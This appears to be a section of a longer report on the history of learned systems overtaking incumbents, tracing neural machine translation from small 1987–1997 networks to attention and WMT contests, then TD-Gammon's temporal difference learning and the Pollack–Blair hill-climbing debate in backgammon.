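Between 1987 and 1997, translation researchers trained neural networks on vocabularies of a few dozen words and reported high scores, but they never compared the networks with a serious translation system on ordinary text. They therefore had no measure of how far their networks were from the incumbent, whereas speech researchers in the 1990s knew this fairly exactly because they entered their networks in the same public tests as the incumbent.

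### Networks for a few dozen words

One of the first attempts was *Several Studies on Natural Language and Back-Propagation* (Allen, 1987), from Bell Communications Research. Allen generated 3,310 English sentences with their Spanish translations. In every sentence, somebody gave or offered something to somebody else. The English vocabulary had 31 words and the Spanish 40, each with its own code of five or six bits. The network received the whole English sentence at once and produced the whole Spanish sentence at once. Allen held back 33 pairs for testing. After two million training presentations, a network with three hidden layers averaged 1.3 wrong words per test sentence, in sentences of at most eleven words. A network with no hidden layer averaged 4.6.

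Allen thought it remarkable that a network with no initial knowledge of grammar had learned this much, and he called the approach "quite promising". His main doubt was whether more complex sentences would overload the networks or whether the greater variety would help them generalize. He also could not tell whether the extra layers had helped or only the extra parameters. The Microsoft speech team answered that question for its own task in 2011 by widening a single layer.

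Koncar and Guthrie (1994), in *A Natural Language Translation Neural Network*, reported a much better score on an equally small task. Their grammar had six slots, each with two to eleven possible words, and could produce 24,750 English sentences, such as "The child runs quickly to the large house". They trained the network on 10,000 of these, paired with Serbo-Croatian translations, and reported that it translated 98 of 100 test sentences entirely correctly. The network had to learn that Serbo-Croatian adjectives change their endings with the noun and the preposition. But the training set held about two fifths of all the sentences the grammar allowed, so a test sentence almost always differed from some training sentence by a single word.

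Both designs had a fixed number of word slots and could not take a longer sentence. Allen had also tried training one network to compress and reproduce English sentences and a second to do the same for Spanish, with a link between the two compressed codes. The results were poor, apparently because the two networks had learned features that did not correspond.

In 1991 Lonnie Chrisman addressed this mismatch in *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, which builds on Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM). A RAAM compresses two vectors into one of the same size. By repeating this step, it can encode a sentence of any length as a single vector and later decode it. Chrisman trained the codes for two languages together, so that a sentence and its translation came to share one code. He used translation to demonstrate a general way of computing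 with such codes, not to build a practical translator. At about the same time, Munro and Tabasko's *Translating Locative Prepositions* used a shared code for meaning, but only to translate prepositions between English and German.

Forcada and Ñeco (1997), in *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, simplified the scheme. Their network encoded the source sentence as a vector and decoded that vector directly into the target sentence, so it no longer had to reproduce the source from the vector. They claimed that this network was easier to train than a pair of RAAMs and computationally more powerful. It learned translation tasks that they described as simple.

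The best-documented experiments of that year used a translator that its designers later named RECONTRA. In *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, Castaño and Casacuberta (1997) complained that earlier neural translators were complex and that preparing their training data took a lot of human effort. They claimed theirs learned directly from pairs of sentences. It was an Elman network, a simple form of the recurrent design that ABBOT used for speech.

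The sentences described circles, squares and triangles that touched or lay above one another, and in an extended version the speaker could also add or remove shapes. The vocabulary had about 30 words. The perplexity was about 3, so predicting the next word was about as hard as choosing between three equally likely words. Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, in *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, compared the network with finite-state transducers, which are networks of states that emit target words as they read source words. They trained both on the same pairs and counted how many of 6,000 new sentences each translated perfectly from Spanish to English:

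| Task | Training pairs | Best transducer (% of sentences) | Neural network (% of sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 500 | 18.9 | 86.7 |
| Descriptions | 1,500 | 58.7 | 97.9 |
| Extended | 500 | 1.1 | 53.1 |
| Extended | 3,000 | 48.7 | 98.4 |

On the simpler task, the network did about as well with 500 pairs as the transducers did with 5,000. The network took days or weeks to train, while the transducers took minutes.

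This was a fair comparison between two experimental methods, but the transducers were not the established method in 1997. A harder test already existed, though no neural translator of the period went through anything similar. In July 1992, DARPA tested translation systems on newspaper articles about company mergers (White, 1993). One entrant was CANDIDE, IBM's statistical system for French to English.

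### The encoder-decoder

The design that later won has two networks trained together, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Forcada (2017) explains it in *Making sense of neural machine translation* using the example sentence "My flight is delayed."

Each word *x*ᵢ first becomes a vector e(*x*ᵢ) of several hundred numbers. The encoder starts from a fixed vector *h*₀ and combines it with e("My") to produce *h*₁. It then combines *h*₁ with e("flight") to produce *h*₂, and so on:

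*h*ᵢ = f(*h*ᵢ₋₁, e(*x*ᵢ))

After the full stop, the last vector, *h*₅, has to represent the whole sentence. The decoder starts from it and computes a probability for every word in the Spanish vocabulary. A well-trained decoder gives the highest probability to "Mi". It then takes "Mi" as input along with its own previous state, and computes a new set of probabilities, in which "vuelo" should come first. It continues through "lleva" and "retraso" until a marker for the end of the sentence becomes the most probable output. The probability of a complete translation *y* is the product of the probabilities at each step:

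P(*y* | *x*) = Π p(*y*ⱼ | *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁, *x*)

In training, the program runs the pair through both networks and adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the human translation. Nobody specifies what the vectors in the middle should contain.

Koehn (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation*, calls both translators of 1997 strikingly similar to the systems that dominated when he wrote. That is accurate for Forcada and Ñeco's design, though Forcada calls the likeness coincidental. It is less accurate for the other translator, an Elman network, which produced the first target word while it was still reading the source. At each step this network received the current word and several words on either side. For the extended task this window covered fourteen words, about the length of a whole sentence, so the network needed little memory.

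Memory was the weak point of recurrent networks. Backpropagation carries the error back through every step of the sentence, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, the error shrinks to about a millionth of its size after twenty words, and the network never learns to keep the early words. Castaño and colleagues avoided this long chain by treating the hidden values fed back from the previous step as fixed inputs during training. The network could therefore carry information forward but could not learn directly which information would be useful many words later.

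The networks of 2014 had gated memory. In one common form, the unit computes a candidate value *c* and a gate *z* between 0 and 1, and mixes the candidate with its old value:

*h*ᵢ = (1 − *z*) × *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *z* × *c*

When *z* is close to 0, the old value stays almost unchanged, and so does the error signal passed back through that step. With a factor of 0.98 per step, two thirds of the signal remains after twenty words. The network learns when to open each gate. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known gated design, long short-term memory (LSTM), in 1997, the same year as the two Spanish neural translators.

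Word vectors are a smaller change than they seem. The 1997 network had one input unit per word, and the weights from that unit to the hidden layer already served as a vector for the word, though the network had to learn a separate vector for each position in its window. The later networks learned one vector per word and used it at every position, which matters far more with a vocabulary of 100,000 words than with one of 30.

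Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, described the best-known of the new systems. The difference in scale is enormous:

| | Castaño and colleagues, 1997 | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3,000 | 12 million |
| Vocabulary | About 30 words in each language | 160,000 English and 80,000 French words |
| Input at each step | 14 words | 1 word |
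| Output begins | With the first source word | After the last source word |
| Memory | 140 plain units | 4 layers of 1,000 gated units in each network |
| Parameters | 80,360 | 384 million |

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal introduced attention in the same month as that system, September 2014. With a plain encoder-decoder, one vector of fixed size has to hold a sentence of any length, and Koehn reports that the early systems fell apart as sentences grew longer. With attention, the program keeps all the encoder's vectors. Before the decoder writes a word, a small network compares its current state *s* with each of them and gives each a score. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the weighted sum to the decoder:

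*a*ᵢ = exp(score(*s*, *h*ᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(score(*s*, *h*ₖ)), context = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

When the decoder is about to output "vuelo", most of the weight should fall on the vector for "flight". Backpropagation trains the scoring network along with the rest because every operation in the chain is smooth, so nobody has to label which words correspond. Neither of the 1997 translators had a similar mechanism.

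### Phrase-based translation

Rule-based systems dominated commercial translation in 1997, but statistical systems replaced most of them over the following decade, while neural translators were out of favour. Like neural translators, statistical systems learned from examples, but they did so by counting, without a neural network. Their standard form dates from a 2003 paper by Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu.

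A phrase-based system starts from a large collection of sentences with their translations. An alignment program estimates which words correspond, using how often they occur in paired sentences. From the aligned text, the system extracts a table of matching word sequences with their frequencies, such as "my flight" with "mi vuelo" and "is delayed" with "lleva retraso". These sequences are called phrases even when they cut across the grammar. To translate a new sentence, the program covers it with phrases from the table, tries different orders, and gives each candidate *x* a score:

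score(*x*) = Σⱼ λⱼ hⱼ(*x*)

Each hⱼ measures one property of a candidate translation. One scores the phrase pairs, another scores the amount of reordering, and the language model scores how natural the output is in the target language. A separate tuning step sets the weights λⱼ to give the best translations on a sample. There are so many possible candidates that the program extends only the most promising partial translations.

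The language model was a large practical advantage because it needs only text in the target language, which is far more plentiful than translated text. The system's main weakness was that it treated each phrase as if it resembled no other, so examples of "my flight" did not help it translate "my journey".

Developers tuned and compared these systems with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference. BLEU measures the proportions of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. BLEU penalizes good translations that are worded differently from the reference, so it is most useful for comparing systems on the same test.

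### From components to whole systems

As in speech recognition, neural networks first returned as components of the statistical systems that dominated the field. In 2006 Holger Schwenk and colleagues used a neural language model to re-rank a statistical system's candidate translations. *From Feature to Paradigm* (Costa-jussà, 2018) traces the spread of such components to word alignment, phrase scoring and reordering. Koehn says that Schwenk's early work brought large improvements in public evaluations, but that others adopted it slowly because of the computation involved and because many groups lacked graphics processors or the experience to use them.

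The most influential component came late, in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014), which gave the neural language model a window of source words as input, along with the preceding target words. The model added three BLEU points to a strong Arabic-English system that already contained an ordinary neural language model. It predicted the next target word from the source and the translation so far, as the decoder in a neural translator does, but it scored only the candidates that the phrase-based system produced.

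In the same year, complete neural systems came close to the incumbent. Sutskever and his colleagues tested theirs on English to French, with material from the 2014 round of an annual contest known as WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Single LSTM encoder-decoder | 30.6 |
| Standard phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM encoder-decoders averaged | 34.8 |
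| Phrase-based baseline, re-ranked by the LSTMs | 36.5 |
| Best entry in the contest | 37.0 |

The averaged networks beat the baseline by a point and a half but trailed the best entry by more than two points, so 2014 is too early to count as the crossover under this report's definition. The result was still remarkable for a system with no phrase table, alignment program or separate language model.

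In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio tested the effect of attention on the same language pair with smaller networks. Their plain encoder-decoder scored 17.8 and the version with attention 26.8, or 28.5 after longer training. The phrase-based system scored 33.3. Much of the remaining gap came from the networks' vocabulary, which was limited to 30,000 words in each language, with a placeholder written for any other word. On sentences without unknown words, the network with attention scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

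Accounts differ on how well neural translation performed in 2015. Costa-jussà says it reached the state of the art that year. According to Koehn, the only pure neural system in one 2015 contest was competitive but lost to traditional systems. Both can be right, because results varied by contest. The online survey *Neural Network Models* credits a Stanford system with state-of-the-art results in a separate 2015 contest, which tested spoken language.

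The next year left little room for dispute. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a set of lecture slides, plots the English-German scores of Edinburgh's contest systems over four years, all measured on the 2013 test set. The 2015 neural system is Montreal's:

| Year | Phrase-based (BLEU) | Syntax-based (BLEU) | Neural (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | |
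| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

The syntax-based systems were statistical systems that also used the grammatical structure of sentences. Edinburgh's best statistical score rose by less than two points in three years. The neural score rose by almost six points in one year, going from three points behind the best statistical score to more than two and a half points ahead. Part of that jump may be due to the change of team.

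Koehn names two refinements behind the final step. Byte pair encoding splits rare words into frequent pieces, so the network can spell out a name or a long German compound instead of using a placeholder. Back-translation lets the network learn from text that exists only in the target language. Developers train a second network to translate in the opposite direction, use it to turn German text into rough English, and add the sentence pairs to the training data, so the decoder learns from genuine German sentences. Before back-translation, only the incumbent method had the advantage of using such text.

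In the 2016 contest a neural system won in almost all language pairs, and in 2017 almost all entries were neural. Google began to replace its phrase-based service with a neural one in late 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that human raters found on average 60 per cent fewer errors in the new system's translations than in the old one's. Google ran this evaluation itself, on isolated simple sentences. The translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization also reported large deployments in 2016.

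### Whether only computing power was missing

The usual explanation for the delay is that the idea was right in 1997 but computers were too slow. Koehn writes that the computation needed far exceeded the resources of the time, so researchers abandoned the idea for almost two decades.

A rough count supports him. The Sutskever network had about 4,800 times as many parameters as the largest Castaño network and was trained on 4,000 times as many sentence pairs. The older networks needed more passes through their data. One of the smaller ones took between 1,000 and 3,000, compared with 7.5 in 2014. Together, these figures imply that training compute grew by a factor of between 50,000 and 140,000. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the 2014 parameters belonged to the word lists and were not used in processing any one word. But even with a factor of 20,000, a training run of one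 week would become one of nearly four centuries on the same machine.

Changes in design, as well as faster computers, account for the improvement. Feeding the source sentence to the encoder in reverse order required no additional computing, yet it raised the score of Sutskever's single network from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it brought the first words of the source closer to the first words of the translation. Attention added nine points to Bahdanau's network, a gain far out of proportion to the extra arithmetic. The score on the English-German test rose from 18.9 to 24.7 in one year, when computers cannot have improved much. Even on the computers of 2014, one 1997 design, unchanged, would still have been a recurrent network with no gates, whose training signal reached back one step, and the other an encoder-decoder that failed on long sentences.

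Defenders of the explanation can reasonably reply that fast computers also led to the missing ideas, by making the experiments possible. Researchers found most of these improvements within about two years of training the first large networks, by looking at where those networks failed. Nobody could notice in 1997 that a single vector was too small for a forty-word sentence, because nobody could train a network on such sentences. I find no better account of why attention, which is simple to write down, did not appear earlier in translation.

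It works less well for gated memory. Its inventors developed it on small artificial problems in 1997, and translation researchers then did not use it for more than fifteen years.

### How much text a network needs

The other common explanation is a shortage of translated text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and phrase-based English-Spanish systems on amounts of text from 0.4 million to 386 million words, doubling each time. With the smallest amount, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system improved much faster as the text increased, and overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words. It led by 25.7 to 24.7 at 24 million words and by 31.1 to 28.4 with all the text. Adding a language model trained on two billion words of Spanish raised the phrase-based system's score with all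 the text to 30.4, so the neural system needed far more than 15 million words to beat this stronger version.

These curves show the opposite of the 1997 finding, in which the network needed a tenth as much data as its rival. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The 1997 task used 30 words and rigid sentences, so 500 examples covered nearly everything the network had to learn. In ordinary text, many words occur only once or twice per million words.

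Even if the threshold of 15 million words is right, English and French had enough data in the 1990s. IBM's researchers trained their statistical models on more than 1.7 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament, which at any ordinary sentence length comes to more than 15 million words. Most other language pairs had much less.

The threshold also depended on how developers trained the network. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Sennrich and Zhang argued that earlier comparisons had used settings suited to large collections of text. They worked on German-to-English translation with transcripts of talks. To adapt the network to small data, they split words into a smaller set of pieces, trained on smaller batches, and randomly switched off many more units and words during training, which discourages memorizing. With only 100,000 words of training text, the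 standard settings scored close to zero, while the adapted network slightly outscored the phrase-based system. With 3.2 million words, the adapted network led by several points.

This lowers the threshold by a factor of about 150, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. They used different languages and material, and Sennrich and Zhang gave the phrase-based system no extra text for its language model, reasoning that neural systems could by then use such text too. Like Ellis and Morgan's rule for speech, the threshold depended on the best training methods at the time, so a forecaster who treated it as a fixed property of neural networks would have been badly wrong.

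### Translation networks as the incumbent

Dedicated translation networks have since become the standard method, and they are now challenged by large language models, general-purpose networks trained to continue text of every kind. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared the contest entries with general language models and commercial translation services on texts chosen for their difficulty. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group in most of the language pairs that human annotators judged. Many of the strongest specialized entries were also language models, with further training on translation. Most of these models use one network, with no separate encoder, to read the source and write the translation as a single continuous text, with attention connecting the two.

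## Backgammon: how TD-Gammon learned and why it worked

In backgammon, learned programs took the lead within a few years. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) described a network that played at an intermediate to advanced level. By the end of 1991, a successor was probably better than every earlier program. Neural speech recognizers, by contrast, needed another two decades from 1991 to take the lead in their field.

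Each player rolls two dice to move fifteen checkers around a track of 24 points, and the two players move in opposite directions. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker, called a blot, hits it and sends it back to the start. Players can also build blocks that hold up the opponent. A win before the loser has taken any checkers off is called a gammon and counts double. Either player can also offer to double the stakes during play, so one game may be worth several points.

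The dice make it hard for a program to look far ahead. There are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so each player's turn (a ply) multiplies the number of positions by roughly 420, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Two plies lead to about 176,000 positions. Backgammon programs therefore depended on their evaluation functions, which programmers built by hand over years of work with experts. The strongest of these programs was probably BKG, written by Hans Berliner in the 1970s, which won a short match against the world champion in 1979.

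### Neurogammon

Gerald Tesauro trained the networks in Neurogammon, his first tournament program, by backpropagation on recorded games by human experts. The networks took as input the number of checkers on each point and some hand-made features that experts consider important. Neurogammon won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London in 1989, and Tesauro (1989), in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, called it the first learning program to win a tournament. The results in Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* list opponents such as Saitek Backgammon and Mephisto Backgammon, but not BKG, so the victory did not settle whether a learned program had surpassed the best incumbent.

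Training on expert moves requires somebody to record thousands of them, and the network also learns the expert's mistakes. Tesauro's next program learned without an expert.

### The temporal difference update

Temporal difference (TD) learning uses the program's own later estimates as the teacher. Suppose that a network gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning, and after the next roll and move gives White 50 per cent. The second estimate is usually the better one because it takes into account what has just happened, so the program adjusts the weights to bring the first estimate closer to it. Richard Sutton published the version that Tesauro used, TD(λ), in 1988. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, writes the change in the weights after step *t* as

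Δ*w*ₜ = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σₖ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇Pₖ, summed over *k* = 1 to *t*

Here *w* is the set of the network's weights, and Pₜ is its estimate of White's probability of winning from the position at step *t*. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustments. Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇Pₖ, which gives the rate at which the estimate at step *k* changes as each weight increases. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction goes to earlier positions. After the last position there is no next estimate, so the program uses the result *z*, which is 1 if White won and 0 if Black won.

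A made-up evaluation function with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are White's lead in the race, *a*, and the number of White's blots, *b*:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(*ua* + *vb*)))

At the start *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0, so the function values a lead and ignores blots. The gradient is P(1 − P)*a* for the weight *u* and P(1 − P)*b* for *v*. The game has only two positions. In the first, the race is level and White has one blot (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), which gives P₁ = 0.5. Black then hits the blot and White falls behind (*a* = −1, *b* = 0), which gives P₂ = 0.378. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0, only the latest position counts in the sum, and the first update is

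Δ*v* = 0.1 × (0.378 − 0.5) × 0.25 × 1 = −0.0031

The weight *u* stays the same because *a* was 0. Black goes on to win, so *z* = 0, and the second update is

Δ*u* = 0.1 × (0 − 0.378) × 0.235 × (−1) = +0.0089

After one game, the function counts a blot as slightly bad and a lead as slightly more valuable than before. It learned about the blot before the game ended, because it already rated falling behind as a disadvantage. With λ = 0.7, the value Tesauro used, the final loss would have lowered *v* by a further 0.0066. With λ = 1, the two changes to *v* add up to −0.0125, the same as if the program had compared the first position directly with the result.

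A single game can be misleading, since Black may have needed a lucky roll to hit. The method relies on such luck averaging out over many thousands of games.

### Learning from a bare board

Tesauro's first TD networks received only a plain description of the board. For each colour on each of the 24 points, three input units showed whether there were one, two or three checkers, and a fourth gave the number beyond three, making 192 units in total. Six more units recorded the checkers that were off the board or waiting to re-enter after a hit, and whose turn it was. The networks had up to 40 hidden units and four outputs, for an ordinary win and a gammon by either side. The program combined these outputs into an expected number of points.

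To choose a move, the program scored the position after every legal move and picked the move that led to the best position for the side to play. The same network played both sides from the first game. Its weights were random at the start, and it won about 1 per cent of games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. Its early play was so aimless that games often lasted hundreds or thousands of plies, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Tesauro had expected this experiment to provide only a baseline for more sensible approaches, but within a few thousand games the networks had learned to hit blots, protect their own and build new points.

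For comparison, he trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions in which an expert had chosen the best move. On 500 test positions, these networks agreed with the expert more often than the self-taught ones. But the best self-taught network played better. Over 10,000 games against Gammontool, it won 66.2 per cent, while the best expert-trained network won 59.4 per cent. It also won their direct match, by 55 per cent to 45. Agreement with an expert was a poor measure of playing strength, much as accuracy on single slices of sound had been for speech recognition.

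The self-taught network also matched Neurogammon, winning half of 10,000 games without any of Neurogammon's hand-made features. Larger networks played better but needed more training games, about 50,000 with 10 hidden units and 200,000 with 40. Since each game also took longer to compute, total training time grew with the square of the number of weights. Training took several hours on an IBM workstation for the smallest network and two weeks for the largest.

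### TD-Gammon and the experts

The program that became famous used human knowledge. Tesauro's shorter conference paper, also titled *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, describes a network that received all of Neurogammon's features along with the board. It had 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights, and played more than 300,000 training games in over a month of computing. It won 73 per cent of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60 per cent against Neurogammon. The features clearly helped, but the network was also twice as large and had trained for longer, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

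Networks of this kind were the basis of TD-Gammon 1.0 and its successors. Version 1.0 judged each move by the position it led to. Version 2.0 trained on many more games and searched two plies, so it also considered the opponent's replies. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games. Decisions about doubling the stakes came from a formula added after training, which used the network's estimates. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the results against leading human players:

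| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0, 1992 | Several top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.025 |

These samples are too small to rank the program precisely. Robertie, a former world champion, trailed until the last game of the 40-game session, when he pulled ahead. The difference between the results of versions 1.0 and 2.0 could easily be luck. In 1998 the program lost a 100-game series against the world champion by eight points, which also suggests it was close to the best humans.

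By Robertie's estimates, TD-Gammon passed BKG, the best earlier program, in late 1991. He judged that most commercial programs would lose well over a point per game to a world-class player, the best of them 0.66, BKG 0.3 to 0.4, and TD-Gammon 1.0 0.2 to 0.25. The margin over BKG was small and depended on one expert's judgement. He later placed version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans, which left no reasonable doubt that the learned program was ahead.

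Experts soon started to learn from the program by using it for rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate move several thousand times with different dice and compares the average results. For thirty years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a single checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope that the opponent won't hit it. In TD-Gammon's rollouts, moving one of the two rearmost checkers instead did better. A few players tried this in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from top play. Kit Woolsey, a leading player and analyst, thought the program's positional judgement was far better than his own, though he could still beat it in technical positions where exact calculation matters.

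Other programmers repeated the success. In a Cambridge master's thesis, Boyan (1992) confirmed Tesauro's results with his own implementation. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon with a shallow search surpassed the best human players, and that at least two other neural programs appeared to as well.

### What made backgammon suitable

Tesauro's view of the dice changed as the results came in. In 1992 he wrote that they presumably made backgammon harder to learn than a game without chance, because a good move can lose and a bad one can win. By 1995 he counted them among the main reasons for TD-Gammon's success. Both effects are plausible, but he had predicted only the harmful one.

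The dice help by pushing the program into a variety of positions that it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, a program that always plays the move it rates highest may repeat a narrow range of games that never expose the flaws in its strategy. Earlier researchers had run into this problem with self-play in checkers and Go.

Even beginners' backgammon games end, because checkers move backwards only when they are hit. In a game where pieces can move back and forth indefinitely, two random players might never finish, and the network would then have no result to learn from.

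The value of a backgammon position is also comparatively easy to learn. Because of the dice, a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only a little. In chess, every position is won, lost or drawn with perfect play, and one small change can turn a win into a loss. Some basic principles of backgammon, such as "blots are bad", are linear, which means that a program can give each feature a fixed value and add the values up. The networks learned these principles first, and they were enough to beat typical beginners. The networks learned exceptions later. For example, a player's seventh point is useful for blocking while other checkers still have to come home, but a liability once they have. Judging it correctly takes a hidden layer, which can make the value of one feature depend on others.

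Shallow search was enough partly because many of the network's errors cancelled out. Its estimates were commonly off by about 10 percentage points, while good and bad moves often differed by 1 point or less. But the positions after two candidate moves look very similar, so a network tends to misjudge both by about the same amount and can still rank them correctly. Tesauro gives an example of two moves whose true winning chances are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move despite its large errors, while a very accurate network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong one.

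Training also took little computation. The program produced its own games, so it never ran out of examples, and TD-Gammon had 25,000 weights, about a hundredth as many as the SPRACH speech network of 1998. A month on one workstation was therefore enough, whereas the computers of the 1990s were not powerful enough for realistic translation.

These explanations are reasonable, but Tesauro identified most of them after the fact and from a single game. Backgammon has all these properties, so its results cannot show which were essential.

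### Pollack and Blair's experiment

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University tried to find out how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to TD learning by leaving it out. They argued that once a problem has been set up to suit a learning method, researchers should also try the weakest possible method on it, to see how much the stronger one contributes.

Their network was much like Tesauro's version with 20 hidden units. It had one extra input, which showed whether the two sides could still hit each other, and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained it by hill-climbing:

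1. Add small random numbers to all the champion's weights to create a challenger.
2. Play pairs of games between the two, with the same dice for both games of a pair and the order of play reversed.
3. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move each of the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's.

The small step in the third stage keeps a good champion from changing much when a challenger wins by luck. The requirement rose to five wins out of six and then seven out of eight as training went on. The method learned only from which network had won, without backpropagation or any estimate of the chance of winning.

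After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences and made public. The best player the method ever produced won about 45 per cent. Only one of ten repeat runs on the same schedule produced a competitive player. When the requirement rose only after challengers had begun to win more than 15 per cent of contests, all ten runs succeeded.

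Pollack and Blair attributed TD-Gammon's success to both self-play and the nature of the game. To test self-play, they trained networks against fixed opponents, which were champions saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. Networks that trained against their own current champion did better than networks trained against any of the fixed ones. A fixed opponent is too strong at first or too weak later, while the current champion improves along with its challengers.

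They pointed to how often the lead changes hands in backgammon. They took positions from games between copies of their champion and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent. Most moves therefore still affect the result, so a learner can gain something from each. In many other games, an early mistake leaves a lost position, and the learner gains little from the remaining moves. They also thought that frequent reversals and the absence of draws kept a self-taught player from settling into a comfortable routine against itself.

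In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, their first conference paper, Pollack and Blair called TD learning "non-essential" to the program's success. In their 1998 article, they acknowledged that it had provided "some advantage" but still held that it was not the main cause.

### Tesauro's reply

The argument depended on the two methods having produced players of similar strength, which Pollack and Blair had been unable to test. Tesauro had measured his 1992 networks against Gammontool and Neurogammon, which they did not have, and they had used Pubeval. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, ran the missing test, playing 10,000 games for each figure:

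| Hidden units | Training games | Wins against Gammontool (%) | Wins against Pubeval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 50,000 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| 20 | About 100,000 | 61.9 | 55.7 |
| 40 | About 200,000 | 65.5 | 60.2 |

The fair comparison is between networks with 20 hidden units, where the one trained by TD learning won 55.7 per cent of its test games and the one trained by hill-climbing won 40 to 45 per cent. Tesauro converted this gap into 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. If anything, the test favoured the hill-climber, because Tesauro's network had learned to play for gammons, which sometimes meant risking an ordinary win, and the test gave no extra credit for them.

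Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear evaluation function, despite the hidden layer. For a small total *x*, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, close to 1/2 + *x*/4. If all the weights are small, every hidden unit operates on this straight part, and the network computes little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Tesauro repeated the experiment, and his network reached 41 per cent against Pubeval. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving.

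Tesauro's other argument was that Pubeval uses only linear functions, so a network that made good use of its hidden layer should have beaten it. This is weaker evidence than the small weights, because a network can learn nonlinear rules badly and lose to a good linear player. But the small weights came from his own copy of the experiment, which used a different kind of random noise.

Later work mostly supports him. Çakman's Amsterdam master's thesis, *Analysing and Exploiting Transitivity to Coevolve Neural Network Backgammon Players* (2008), describes experiments in which Paul Darwen evolved networks in a larger population. Darwen's method surpassed TD learning for linear networks but did not find the nonlinear structure needed for stronger play, apparently because that would have taken too much computation. Çakman tried a more efficient method, also without success. But other forms of selection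 can produce stronger players. *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports that a program evolved by genetic programming won 58 per cent of 1,000 games against Pubeval, close to the 60.2 per cent of Tesauro's best network from 1992.

Pollack and Blair showed that self-play in backgammon can turn a blank network into a fair player even with a very crude learning method, so the early progress of Tesauro's networks is weaker evidence for TD learning. But their player was too weak for their result to explain how TD-Gammon reached master level, and since they tested only one game, they could not show that backgammon's particular dynamics were responsible. Tesauro's figures show that TD learning with backpropagation added a great deal of strength, but not whether it would have worked without the dice.

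Tesauro had raised this doubt himself in 1995. He expected programs for games without chance to need an artificial source of variety. He added that the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it in chess and Go than in backgammon, so a linear function of the raw board position might play much worse than a beginner and give learning a poor start.

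## Chess, checkers and Othello: attempts to repeat TD-Gammon

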